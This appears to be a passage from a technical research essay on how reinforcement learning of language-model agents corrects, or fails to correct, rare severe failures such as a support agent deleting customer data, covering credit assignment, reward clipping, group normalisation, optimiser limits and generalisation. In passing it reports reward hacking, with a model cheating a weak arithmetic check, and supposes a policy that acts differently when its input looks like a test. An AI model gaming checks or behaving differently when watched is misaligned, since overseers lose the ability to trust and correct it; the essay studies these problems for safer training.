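For an episode of 1,000 actions, the cosine is about 0.03. A cosine of 1 would mean that the update changed only the action at fault, and 0 would mean that it did not affect that action at all. Agents often run for longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, mentions a software-engineering setup whose episodes averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. For an episode of that length, the cosine is 1/8 if one turn is at fault and about 0.003 if one token is.

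Even when the cosine is small, the culprit's probability falls as far as it would if the trainer had penalised it alone, because the other actions' gradients are at right angles to its own. The damage is to the other 999 actions, which receive equally strong pushes. The culprit's correction shrinks, however, if the training code limits the length of the whole update or averages over tokens. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) uses a loss that averages over tokens, dividing each token's push by the number of tokens in the answer.

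Real gradients also differ in length. Samanta and colleagues show that the push on a sampled token's logit is proportional to one minus the token's probability. A token that the policy chose with 99% probability gets a weight of 0.01, while a one-in-a-million token gets almost 1. If a failing episode contained 999 harmless tokens, each chosen with 99% probability, and one culprit with a one-in-a-million probability, and each token had its own logit, the cosine would be 0.95. On a rare input, the policy may choose the culprit with 99.9% probability, and the cosine then falls to about 0.003. The 1/√T estimate, about 0.03 for this episode, is therefore too low for a rare action that is one improbable token and too high for a rare input on which the policy is likely to choose the culprit.

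The gradients of different actions in a shared network are not always at right angles. *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* (Jang, 2026) expands the variance of the summed gradient for an episode of T actions into T variance terms and T(T − 1)/2 covariance terms. In the worst case, where the covariances are all positive, the variance grows as the square of the episode's length. If the cosine between any two of the 1,000 gradients were 0.1, the cosine between the update and the gradient of the action that caused the failure would rise to about 0.32. But most of that update would suppress whatever all 1,000 actions had in common, such as the agent's habit of using tools.

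### How repetition clears harmless actions

Giving every action the whole episode's score is still correct on average. Suppose 100,000 episodes begin with the same greeting, one of them ends in a deletion that loses 1,000 points, and the baseline is the average return. The deletion lowers the baseline by 0.01, so, ignoring ordinary variation, the failing episode has an advantage of −999.99 and each of the other 99,999 has an advantage of +0.01. These advantages sum to zero, so the updates to the greeting's probability cancel. The delete command occurs only in the failing episode, so nothing offsets its penalty.

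After a single failure, very little of this cancellation has happened. Suppose the agent uses two greetings equally often. In the episode with the deletion, the logit of the greeting it used falls half as far as that of the delete command. Over 100 failures, each greeting occurs in about 50, so most of the pushes on it cancel. The typical net push on a greeting is about 5% of the total push on the delete command. At one failure in 100,000 episodes, a run needs at least ten million episodes to sample 100 failures. If the steps are large, the first few failures may distort harmless behaviour long before that.

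Training on more episodes does not stop the policy gradient from discouraging an action that leads to failures but is not itself the mistake. If one in a thousand episodes in which the agent opens a customer's database ends in a deletion, those deletions lower the average score for opening the database by 1 point, as much as a successful task adds. The policy gradient then correctly discourages opening the database, given how the agent currently behaves after opening it. The developer would prefer an agent that opens the database and leaves the data alone, but training favours that behaviour only as the delete command becomes less likely.

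Whole-episode scoring can also cause the opposite error, rewarding mistakes in successful episodes. In *When Implausible Tokens Get Reinforced*, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) found faulty tokens in correct answers to reasoning problems. These might belong to a wrong calculation that a later step bypassed, and GRPO rewards them along with the rest of the answer. To isolate the effect, they built an artificial task whose steps were independent and had their own rewards. Crediting each step with its own reward always worked better than whole-episode credit. The gap widened with longer episodes, fewer correct actions and smaller groups of answers.

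Lou and colleagues propose a remedy called TACO, which reduces the positive credit of a token that is much less probable than expected given the policy's uncertainty at that point. If a delete command happened to do no harm, it could be such a case, and TACO would reinforce it less. TACO would not make the command less likely, because it only scales down rewards. In their tests on mathematics and science problems, TACO consistently outperformed GRPO.

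### Reward-to-go and learned critics

The simplest way to narrow the blame is to score each action only by the rewards that come after it, a rule called reward-to-go. An action cannot affect rewards already received, so leaving them out removes noise without biasing the update. If the agent deletes data at step 3 of 1,000 and the judge records the penalty immediately, only the first three actions share it, and the cosine rises from 0.03 to 0.58. If the deletion comes at step 700, the cosine rises only to 0.04.

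Reward-to-go doesn't help if the judge gives a single score at the end, because every action comes before the only reward. Jang shows that the update is then identical to one that treats the whole answer as a single action. He adds that language-model developers usually use final scores because rewards for individual tokens are hard to define and often wrong. Assigning blame may be easier for some rare severe failures, such as a database deletion, because a log records exactly when the deletion happened. A leak of confidential information has no such record and may be discovered only weeks later.

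A learned critic, like the one in PPO, can give each action its own score, called an advantage, based on how much the critic's prediction changes from before the action to after it. If the prediction drops from 0.8 to −1,000 when the agent runs the delete command, that command gets nearly all the blame, and the harmless actions around it get advantages close to zero.

But a critic learns such predictions from past returns, so training must already have sampled some failures. Until it has trained on a deletion, the critic predicts about 0.8 both before and after the command, and the drop appears only where the judge applies the penalty. In generalised advantage estimation, the usual formula, a setting λ determines how far that drop spreads back to earlier actions. If λ is 1, every earlier action receives the full penalty, as under whole-episode credit. If λ is 0.95, the last action before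 the penalty receives all of it, but an action 100 steps earlier receives only about 0.6%. If the penalty came at the end of a long episode, well after the deletion, training would then barely correct the deletion and would suppress the agent's closing message.

Every completed deletion leads to the penalty, so the critic may need only a few examples to learn the connection if deletions leave a recognisable trace in the text. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, collecting those examples still takes several hundred thousand episodes. Predicting the risk before the command is much harder, because the expected loss at that point is only 0.01.

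### Step-level scores and hindsight credit

A trainer can also have people or a model grade each step directly. A network trained to do this is called a process reward model. Some developers train it on steps that people have marked as right or wrong. Others run the policy several times from each step and train the network on the average result. The second method misses failures that are too rare to show up in a few runs. If a step leads to a deletion in one continuation out of a thousand, a sample of 16 continuations has less than a 2% chance of including a deletion.

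People and written rules can penalise a dangerous action even when it causes no harm. For example, a rule could deduct points whenever the agent issues a delete command without first checking for a backup, including the many times when a backup exists. Penalising these near misses gives training far more events to learn from than completed disasters alone would. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, by Feng, Sun and colleagues, used a similar designed measure to pick out critical moments in simulated traffic. It estimated the crash risk over a short period, such as the next second, and classed 99.3% of the steps as uncritical. However, a rule covers only the dangers that its writer thought of.

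Zhang cautions that scores for single steps, such as those from critics and process reward models, are only proxies for what an action caused unless the trainer checks them against what happens when the agent takes a different action from the same state.

Hindsight credit assignment works backwards from the outcome. A second network, the hindsight model, learns to predict which action the policy took in a given situation, given the reward r that came later. If h(a | s, r) is its prediction and π(a | s) is the policy's own probability, the update for that situation is

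$$r\sum_a \nabla_\theta\,\pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{h(a\mid s,r)}{\pi(a\mid s)}$$

Suppose the policy deletes data with probability one in 100,000 at one step and could not have done so at any other. A penalty then means the agent used the delete command at that step, so h is 1 and the ratio is 100,000. The penalty doesn't help predict which greeting the agent chose, so every ratio for the greeting is 1. Those terms add up to zero, because changes in the probabilities always cancel. An accurate hindsight model would therefore put no blame on the greeting, even after a single failure.

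*Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) tests a hindsight estimator in a bandit problem with two actions and a perfect hindsight model. When both actions were equally likely, the estimator's gradient variance was 0.11, compared with 5.99 for REINFORCE. When the policy chose one action 90% of the time, the variances were 0.01 and 2.17. The paper also uses a 50-step task in which only the first action matters and every step before the last gives a random reward. With perfect hindsight models for both, the new method learned this task much faster than an earlier hindsight method that handles immediate rewards as REINFORCE does. The new method kept an advantage when both had to learn their hindsight models, in tasks with long delays and noisy rewards.

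The main difficulty with rare failures is learning the hindsight model. Ramesh and colleagues explain that the correct prediction depends on the current policy, so trainers usually fit the model only to the latest data and cannot rely on stored episodes. A batch of 10,000 episodes has about a 10% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 episodes. A common design adds to the difficulty by starting the hindsight model from the policy's probabilities. Until the model has learned what a deletion implies, h equals π for every action, so all the ratios are 1 and the penalty produces no update, even for the action that caused the failure. Whole-episode credit would at least have made the delete command less likely. Ramesh and colleagues also find that ordinary critics are still the better choice when informative rewards closely follow the actions.

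### Replaying from a chosen step

Resetting the agent to the same point in an episode several times produces several continuations with a shared past. Differences in their scores therefore come from what the agent did after the reset or from chance in the environment.

Samanta and colleagues built a training method on this idea. For each problem, it samples answers until one is wrong and asks the model to identify the first faulty step in that answer. It then samples four continuations from just before that step and four answers from the beginning. GRPO compares the scores within each group of four, and the update leaves the shared opening of the continuations unchanged.

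They trained two models, with 14 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 400 mathematics problems. The method scored highest of those compared on seven of ten benchmarks with the larger model and six with the smaller. In a coding test, it reached a given pass rate two to three times as fast as GRPO. Resetting to randomly chosen steps did about as well as GRPO, so the gain depended on finding the right step. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to check the chosen steps in coding, and about half were at or before the real error. From those points, at least one of four continuations succeeded 28.7% of the time, compared with 16.3% when the reset came after the error.

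Their theory suggests the benefit is greatest when useful reset points are rare. If a fraction q of the states the policy visits offer a clearly better action, sampling only those states reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of 1/q² and raises the guaranteed improvement per update by a factor of roughly 1/q. The proof assumes a perfect test for such states and covers only a single update.

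But a rare action does not create a state of that kind. Just before the deletion, the policy already chooses a safe command 99,999 times in 100,000, so the best alternative improves the average return by only 0.01 points. If the trainer resets the agent to that moment, all four continuations will almost certainly leave the data alone and avoid the penalty. The method also excludes the original failing answer from the update, so if it were applied unchanged to a rare deletion, it would locate the faulty step and then discard the only example of the behaviour that the trainer wants to correct. It also needs a failing episode first, and uses plain GRPO when it finds none.

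Resets would be more useful for finding the action that caused the failure, so that the trainer could penalize that action alone. In the simplest case, replays almost never end in a deletion if they start before that action, and always do if they start after it. The trainer can replay from the middle of the failed episode, check whether the replays end in a deletion, and keep halving the range that contains the action. About ten reset points are enough to find one action among 1,000. This method needs only one failure, whereas averaging over whole episodes needs many. It works less well if several actions contributed or if the agent often recovers from the mistake.

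The comparison is valid only if the replay restores the agent's situation. Zhang proves that the average difference in return between an action and an alternative is an unbiased measure of the action's effect if both start from the same restored state and continue under the same conditions. Feeding the earlier text back into the model does not restore the records that the support agent deleted, so a valid replay needs a snapshot of the database and of any other system the agent has changed. Zhang also constructs a case in which a hidden condition determines the action, and the same logs are consistent with the action helping or doing harm. Zhang recommends repeating nominally identical replays to measure how much their results vary by chance.

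## Checking that severity survives the reward and the optimiser

Even when training samples the failure and assigns the penalty to the right action, the parameter update may not reflect the penalty's size. The earlier calculations multiplied C by a step size and applied the result in full. Real training code limits extreme numbers at several points, and some of these limits give a penalty of 1,000 points the same effect as a penalty of 1.

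Suppose the support agent makes eight attempts at a task. Seven score 1, and the other deletes the data and scores −C. Each row of the table shows one common treatment applied to the −C score.

| Treatment of the score | C = 1 | C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1,000 |
| Clip rewards to between −5 and 5 | −1 | −5 |
| Pass rewards through a sigmoid | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Subtract the group's average | −1.75 | −876 |
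| Subtract the average and divide by the group's standard deviation | −2.65 | −2.65 |

### Bounded and clipped rewards

A sigmoid is an S-shaped function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. It turns a success worth 1 point into 0.73, so the gap between a success and a deletion is 0.46 when the deletion's penalty, C, is 1 and 0.73 when C is 1,000. Penalties of ten points and ten million points produce almost the same output.

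A learned reward model can lose information about severity before any clipping. Developers usually train such models on pairs of answers, so that the difference between two scores equals the log-odds that a rater prefers the first answer. If raters prefer a safe answer to a deletion 999 times in 1,000, the gap is about 6.9 points. Raters may reject a rude reply just as consistently, which would produce the same gap even though the deletion is more severe.

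A cap can also change which behaviour earns the highest average reward. Suppose a shortcut raises the agent's success rate from 80% to 81% but causes a deletion in one task in 10,000. With the full penalty of 1,000 points, the shortcut gains 0.01 points per task and loses 0.1, so training should discourage it. With a cap of 5 points, the loss is 0.0005, and training favours the shortcut as long as it causes deletions in fewer than one task in 500.

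Trainers have good reasons to bound rewards. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), a lower ceiling on the reward reduced reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores without doing what the developer wanted. But a ceiling limits only high rewards, so a trainer can keep it and still allow large penalties for the worst answers.

If the code fixes the floor at −5, giving 0.005 points for a success preserves the ratio of 1,000 to 1. The trainer must also reduce the weights of any other terms in the objective by the same factor, or they will outweigh the reward for ordinary work.

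### Group normalisation

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and commonly divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one of G answers is a failure and the others all score d points more. The failure is then d(G − 1)/G below the average, and the standard deviation is d√(G − 1)/G. The failure's advantage is therefore

$$A_{\text{fail}}\;=\;-\,\frac{d\,(G-1)/G}{d\,\sqrt{G-1}\,/G}\;=\;-\sqrt{G-1}$$

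The gap d cancels, so the result doesn't depend on how severe the failure is. When one of eight answers fails and the other seven are good, the failure gets −2.65 and each of the others gets +0.38, whether the failure is a deletion or an unhelpful answer.

Some code uses the sample standard deviation, which gives an advantage of −(G − 1)/√G, or −2.47 for eight answers. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that no set of rewards can produce an advantage of greater absolute size under this convention. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two answers per group, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards.

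With eight answers, the division increases the size of the failure's advantage when the gap is less than about 3 points and reduces it when the gap is larger. In the one-logit model, GRPO with eight answers therefore corrects a rare failure, on average, as if C were 2.65. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that with right-or-wrong rewards and very large groups, the division multiplies a prompt's weight by 1/√(p(1 − p)). For a failure rate of one in a million, that factor would be 1,000, but only if the groups were large enough to contain such failures regularly. With eight answers, it is about 3.

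A severe failure can also make an ordinary mistake in the same group look like a success. Suppose six attempts score 1, one is unhelpful and scores 0, and one deletes the data. With a penalty of 1,000 for the deletion, the unhelpful attempt gets an advantage of +0.375, almost the same as a success at +0.378. With a penalty of 1, the unhelpful attempt would get −0.90. Removing the division by the standard deviation does not solve this problem, because subtracting the average alone still gives the unhelpful attempt +124.

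Whether severity survives depends on the variant of GRPO:

| Method | Divides the centred reward by | Does a penalty of 1,000 differ from 1? |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Group's standard deviation | No, if the other rewards are equal |
| DAPO | Group's standard deviation, after discarding groups with equal rewards | No, if the other rewards are equal |
| Dr. GRPO | Nothing | Yes |
| RLOO | Nothing | Yes |
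| Batch-level scaling | Standard deviation of the whole batch | Partly |
| MaxRL | Group's average reward | Yes, but the sign can reverse |

Bay and Yearick show that Dr. GRPO's advantages equal RLOO's apart from a constant factor. The groups that DAPO discards would have given no update under GRPO either, but they include any group in which all eight attempts delete the data. A trainer who inspects only the groups that DAPO keeps will miss these failures.

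Batch-level scaling keeps some of the difference. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares it with group scaling, using batches of 384 episodes. In a batch of that size, the support agent's deletion would get an advantage of about −4 with a penalty of 1 and −17 with a penalty of 1,000. The larger penalty would also shrink the advantages of ordinary episodes in that batch by a factor of more than 100.

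MaxRL, one of the variants in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), suits rewards of 0 and 1. It divides each advantage by the group's average reward, which is about −124 if the group has one deletion at −1,000 and seven successes at 1. Dividing by this negative number would reverse the sign of every advantage and reward the deletion.

Li, Wang and colleagues found that the division can weaken the effect of a deliberately enlarged penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles with a weak check that the model had learned to cheat. A stronger check examined 28% of the answers that passed. To make up for the answers it skipped, they lowered the reward for each caught cheat from −0.8 to −5.94. Without the division, cheating fell from about a quarter of answers to 0.82% by the last ten of 40 steps, but with the division it was still at 19.06%. They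 ran each version once. In another single run, on programming problems and with the division, training suppressed cheating even when the penalty was −0.25 instead of −2.5.

The evidence on whether to keep the division for ordinary training is mixed. *GDPO* (2026) trained a small model to use software tools, with separate rewards for correct calls and correct format. Without the division, none of the model's outputs had the correct format, compared with 76% under standard GRPO, although average accuracy was similar. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports faster improvement without the division. It used graded rewards and multiplied every centred reward by 6, which preserves the ratio between large and small penalties. In 80-step runs of a 1-billion-parameter model, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* found that variants differed no more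 than repeated runs did. None of these three tests included a rare penalty hundreds of times larger than the ordinary rewards.

### Limits inside the optimiser

With the usual clip range of 0.2, PPO stops a penalised action from contributing to the gradient once its probability has fallen by 20%. The clip has no effect on the first update from a batch because the probability has not yet moved, so a large penalty can push the probability far past that limit in one step. The clip matters when the code makes several smaller updates from the same batch.

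If the clip stopped every correction at exactly 20%, reducing a failure rate from one in a million to one in a billion would take 31 sampled failures and about 4 billion episodes. Any penalty large enough to reach that limit would require the same numbers of failures and episodes.

Gradient-norm clipping shrinks the whole batch's gradient to a set length, often 1.0, whenever it is longer than that, without changing its direction. Suppose a batch contains 256 episodes, and each contributes a gradient of length 1 per point of advantage before averaging. With a limit of 1.0, a single failure reaches the limit by itself at a penalty of about 256 points. Beyond that, a larger penalty no longer lengthens the update and only shrinks the share that comes from the other 255 episodes.

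Adam, the optimiser that most language-model training uses in some form, then sets the step for each parameter separately. It keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of its square. With the usual constants, and ignoring a correction that matters only early in training, the size of each step is

$$\alpha\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}},\qquad m_t=0.9\,m_{t-1}+0.1\,g_t,\qquad v_t=0.999\,v_{t-1}+0.001\,g_t^2$$

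where α is the learning rate. If one gradient is much larger than all the others, m is about 0.1g and v is about 0.001g². The size of g cancels, and the parameter moves by 0.1/√0.001, or about 3.2 learning rates. The running average m keeps pushing in the same direction afterwards, by about 10% less at each step, so the total movement approaches 32 learning rates.

| Size of the spike relative to ordinary gradients | First step, in learning rates | Total movement, in learning rates | Ordinary updates just afterwards |
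|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | Unchanged |
| 10 | 0.95 | 9.5 | 5% smaller |
| 100 | 3.0 | 30 | 3.3 times smaller |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 32 | 32 times smaller |
| 1,000,000 | 3.2 | 32 | 32,000 times smaller |

Beyond a certain size, a larger penalty does not increase the correction and only slows learning from other episodes. After a gradient spike 1,000 times the ordinary size, v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, takes about 7,000 steps to return to near its usual level. Gradient-norm clipping reduces this slowdown if it comes before Adam, as it normally does, because it shrinks the spike before it enters the running averages.

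These numbers depend on the constants. Li, Wang and colleagues used 0.99 instead of 0.999 for the second average in their programming runs. With that value, a dominant spike moves a parameter by 1 learning rate immediately and about 10 in total, and its damping effect fades about ten times faster.

If ordinary episodes hardly affect a parameter, even a penalty of 1 produces a dominant spike there. Penalties of 1 and 1,000 then both move that parameter by about 32 times the learning rate. The resulting change in the failure's probability depends on how many parameters move together, so Adam's limit on each parameter's movement does not cap the total correction at a fixed size. But because of that limit, the one-logit model's relation between ηC and the failure rate for plain gradient steps no longer holds.

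A trainer can test the whole chain from a saved copy of the model and its optimiser state. The trainer puts a recorded deletion into a training batch and runs the update with C = 1, then repeats this from the same saved copy with C = 1,000. Each run should continue for about 50 steps on identical ordinary batches, because Adam spreads the correction over many steps. The trainer then compares how much the log-probability of the delete command changed in each run. If the two changes are the same, some part of the code has removed the severity, and the trainer can find that part by switching off one limit at a time.

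### How the KL penalty limits the final correction

The deduction for drifting from the starting model, or reference policy, is usually β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for an output to the reference policy's, averaged over the policy's own outputs.

In the case of two outcomes, safe behaviour with a reward of 0 and failure with a reward of −C, the trainer maximises

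$$-Cp\;-\;\beta\left[p\log\frac{p}{p_{\text{ref}}}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\right]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}\;=\;\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\;e^{-C/\beta}$$

Even perfect training therefore lowers the odds of failure only by a factor of e^(C/β). If a cap reduces C to 5 and β is 1, the odds fall to 1/148 of the reference odds. A failure rate of one in a million becomes one in 148 million, which is still about seven deletions in a billion tasks. With the full penalty of 1,000, the remaining odds would be effectively zero.

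Group normalisation tightens the limit further. With eight answers per group, rare failures and a separate KL term, an effective penalty of 2.65 replaces C in the exponent. At β = 1, the policy's odds of failure are then about 1/14 of the reference policy's.

Trainers often use much smaller values of β. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* compares 0.01 with 0.1, and Li, Wang and colleagues used 0.001 in one environment and no KL penalty in the other. With β = 0.1 and a cap of 5, the optimal odds of failure would be about 5 × 10²¹ times lower than the reference odds, so the shortage of sampled failures would limit the correction long before the KL penalty did. C must be at least about 14 times β, after any capping or normalisation, to allow a millionfold reduction in the odds.

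### Why trainers keep these limits

Clipping and normalisation protect the policy from the judge's false alarms. An ordinary success has an advantage of about 0.2. Without these limits, a false report of a deletion would push the policy 5,000 times as hard as that success does, away from whatever the agent did in that episode.

Large penalties can reduce accuracy even when the judge is right. In Li, Wang and colleagues' arithmetic puzzles, the enlarged penalties without normalisation kept late cheating below 1% in all three runs, but accuracy on new problems was 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points lower than with the paper's proposed method. That method gives each caught cheat a reward of −0.8 and concentrates the checks on groups with few passing answers. Checking every passing answer with the same −0.8 gave accuracy within about two percentage points of the proposed method.

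The enlarged penalties have the same average gradient as a full check without normalisation, so their extra noise is a likely cause of the lower accuracy. Many moderate penalties seem safer than a few enormous ones with the same average, if the trainer can obtain more examples of the failure.

### When the reward scores a severe failure as good

The cases so far assume that the judge marks the failure as bad. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) examines rewards that equal an output's true value plus a positive error. The name comes from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it.

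The result depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t increases. The paper proves that if it is, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average score with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference, but their true value is no better than the reference's. Such a policy behaves normally almost all the time but very occasionally produces an output with an enormous error.

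For example, suppose the probability of an error above t points is 1/t² under the reference policy. A new policy could produce outputs with errors above a billion points one time in a million. Its average score would rise by at least 1,000 points, while its KL divergence would be only about 0.00003. If those outputs were harmful, training would reinforce this rare severe failure, and a KL penalty would do almost nothing to prevent it.

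The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. In the example, the reference policy produces those outputs with probability 10⁻¹⁸, so an ordinary run would never sample one. If a run did sample one, a score of a billion points would be easy to spot in the training logs. This objection is weaker for errors too small to stand out. It would also fail if a model had learned to pursue its score in general and could work out how to exploit an error it had never triggered.

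*Catastrophic Goodhart* found little sign of heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The tests used 30,000 sequences of random tokens, 16,000 sequences that a chat model wrote, and a search for token sequences with very high rewards. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. Samples of this size reveal little about errors rarer than one in 100,000, and the search did not cover every possible sequence. The paper notes that a bounded reward prevents the problem, which is another reason to cap rewards at the top while leaving room for large penalties at the bottom.

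Smaller scoring errors can be dangerous because their effect compounds during training. If the judge scores a deletion D points above safe behaviour, each sampled deletion in the one-logit model multiplies the odds of another by e^(ηD), so the next one arrives sooner. With ηD = 0.1 and a starting rate of one in a million, deletions become common after roughly 10 million episodes.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies reward errors by their effect on how fast the true average reward rises. An error is harmful if it scores a bad output above the best one, but it can also slow training if it gives a middling score to a bad output that the policy is likely to produce. An error is usually harmless if the mistaken score is still below the policy's starting average reward. By this standard, scoring a deletion at −1 instead of −1,000 is harmless, because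 training still discourages the deletion. However, the analysis covers only rewards between −1 and 1, which leaves out extreme severity.

They also class errors on improbable outputs as harmless. They prove that if two reward functions differ only on outputs with a very low starting probability, the resulting policies stay close for a limited time, even with exact gradients. This holds whichever reward function is correct, so the same bound limits the effect of a mistaken reward and the effect of a correct penalty on a one-in-a-million deletion.

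The guarantee is too weak to keep a severe failure rare. It allows the policies to differ by up to

$$\tfrac12\,\Delta\,p_0\,e^{10B^2T}$$

in total variation distance, the largest possible difference in the probability they give to any set of outputs. Here Δ is the size of the reward error, p₀ is the starting probability of the affected outputs, B is the length of the longest feature vector (the numbers that describe an output), and T is the training time, which is roughly the step size times the number of updates. With Δ = 2, B = 1 and p₀ at one in a million, the limit at T = 1 is about 2.2%. A failure could therefore rise from one in a million to about 2% without violating the guarantee. By T = 1.4, the limit exceeds 100% and rules out nothing.

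The result doesn't cover rare inputs on which the policy usually fails, because the failure is the probable output on those inputs. Shang and colleagues simulated such a case and showed that a middling score can delay learning. They gave the best output a reward of 1, a more likely output 0.8 and all the others −1. Training first concentrated on the 0.8 output and stalled there, but when they lowered its reward to −1, the policy moved straight to the best output. A judge that deducts only 0.2 points when an agent completes a task but deletes unrelated data could cause the same delay.

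In their analysis, an output's logit changes partly because of its own reward, in proportion to the output's probability, and partly because of the rewards of outputs with similar features. For a one-in-a-million deletion, the effect of its own reward is tiny, so rewards for similar but much more common actions can determine whether the deletion becomes more or less likely.

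## Judging whether correction spreads to failures never sampled

Most calculations so far gave each failure its own logit, so only samples of that failure could correct it. In a language model, actions share weights, so penalising a support agent's other actions also changes how likely it is to delete a customer's data. This is the strongest objection to the sampling argument, because penalising common, milder failures or teaching the model a general aversion to harm might remove a severe failure that training never samples.

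### How an update reaches an unsampled failure

Suppose training samples output y to input x and gives it the advantage A. If the step is small, the update changes the log-probability of another output y′, to an input x′ that may not be in the batch, by about

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\;\approx\;\eta\,A\;\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The dot product is positive when the same change in the parameters makes both outputs more likely. A penalty for y then makes y′ less likely too. If the dot product is zero, the penalty has no effect on y′, and if it is negative, the penalty makes y′ more likely.

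Let the overlap κ be the distance that the severe failure's logit moves when training moves the milder failure's logit by one unit. If κ stays constant and training samples only the milder failure, then

$$\frac{\text{severe odds after}}{\text{severe odds before}}\;=\;\left(\frac{\text{mild odds after}}{\text{mild odds before}}\right)^{\kappa}$$

Suppose the support agent overwrites a file without asking in one task in 100, and training reduces this to one in 10,000. This reduction takes about 46 sampled failures and roughly 100,000 episodes if ηC = 0.1 for an overwritten file. If the agent deletes customer data in one task in a million, there is about a 90% chance that those episodes contain no deletion. The table shows what happens to the deletion rate when no deletion is sampled.

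| Overlap κ | Deletion rate afterwards | Deletions in a billion tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 million | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 in a million | 630 |
| 0 | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| −0.1 | 1.6 in a million | 1,600 |

When the overlap between the two failures is large, training on the milder one also corrects the severe one, which direct sampling could not have done in a run of this length. This correction slows as the milder failure becomes rare.

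In a real network, κ changes during training, and nobody can compute it for a failure that nobody has thought of. A trainer who can write out an example of the severe failure can estimate κ by comparing the example's log-probability before and after training on the milder failure, but the estimate covers only that wording in that situation.

Zhao and colleagues' other indirect route is weaker and needs no shared parameters. Making good outputs more likely makes the rest less likely, because probabilities sum to one. If training raises the probability of the correct command from 90% to 99% and leaves the proportions among the other commands unchanged, each of the others, including the deletion, becomes ten times less likely. A clumsy but harmless command is reduced by the same factor as the deletion. The effect is also limited to one situation, so better answers to ordinary prompts don't make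 failures on a rare input less likely through this route.

The same effect can work in reverse. If training eliminates a mildly bad command that had a probability of 10%, that 10% goes to the other commands. If there is no overlap between them, each of the others, including the deletion, becomes about 11% more likely.

### What makes the overlap large or small

Correction is likely to spread to a severe failure that was never sampled when it has the same cause as failures that training does sample. Suppose an agent overwrites files and deletes data because it never checks whether an action can be undone. Penalties for overwriting could teach it to check, which would also prevent the deletions. But if it deletes data because it misreads an unusual date format in a retention policy, those penalties probably won't help.

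The network also has to represent the two failures similarly, so that changing one set of internal features affects both. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on search tasks gradually undid a model's earlier safety training, and identified a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponded to harmful searches. When the reward included a penalty for queries that moved towards that direction, search safety returned to its earlier level within 200 training steps, with no extra training data and 0.3% more computation. Such a penalty can apply to an episode in which nothing harmful happened, but it would affect an unsampled severe failure only if that failure used the same direction.

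Correction is less likely to spread between failures that have different triggers. If every sampled failure occurred in a customer chat, the policy could learn either "don't do this" or "don't do this in customer chats", because both rules fit the data equally well. The extreme case is a policy that behaves differently when its input looks like a test. It is penalised only on inputs that look like tests, so the penalties may change its behaviour only on those inputs. Training could then have almost no effect on failures in real use, even if the harmful act is exactly the same.

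### The long-tail argument

A severe failure with many independent causes is harder still. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an essay by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, argues that fixing problems as they come up cannot deal with such failures. In one of its examples, a fire insurance company responds to each fire by preventing others of the same kind. After some years the company has eliminated 95% of fires, but the disasters that could bankrupt it are as likely as before, because large fires have different causes from small ones. The company has also lost the smaller fires that served as warnings.

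The essay's other example is a self-driving car with 100 subsystems. Wentworth calculates that if any six of them can interact in a new way to cause a problem, there are 100⁶, or a trillion, distinct places where problems can occur. This figure counts the same six subsystems again in every order and allows repeats. There are about 1.2 billion different sets of six, which is still too many to fix one at a time. If failures are spread evenly over 1.2 billion causes, fixing a million of them lowers the failure rate by less than 0.1%.

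One commenter objected that failures of real cars don't look like this. Typically, a single subsystem makes a single error, such as mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding it. There are many possible six-way interactions, but that doesn't make them likely. Another commenter doubted that small fires could be warnings of disasters with unrelated causes. Preventing small fires loses no useful warning if the causes are unrelated, and should help to prevent large fires if they are related.

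A trainer can check how often causes repeat by sorting the failures found so far by cause. The share of failures whose cause has appeared only once is the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will have a new cause. If 5 failures out of 100 have such a cause, that chance is about 5%. If 90 do, it is about 90%, which is the situation Wentworth describes.

Even there, his conclusion also assumes that patching one problem doesn't fix the others, which is the point in dispute. This means assuming that the overlap between causes is zero, but a small overlap can be enough. Suppose training samples 1,000 causes and makes each of them 100 times less likely, and any two causes have an overlap of 0.01. If all the overlaps are positive, they add up, and a cause that training never sampled becomes about 66 times less likely. If half of them are negative, they mostly cancel, and the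 unsampled cause typically becomes up to about four times more or less likely. If training sampled only one cause and the overlap was positive, the unsampled cause would become about 5% less likely. Training can therefore correct an unsampled failure more when it weakly shares a common element with many sampled failures than when it is moderately similar to one of them.

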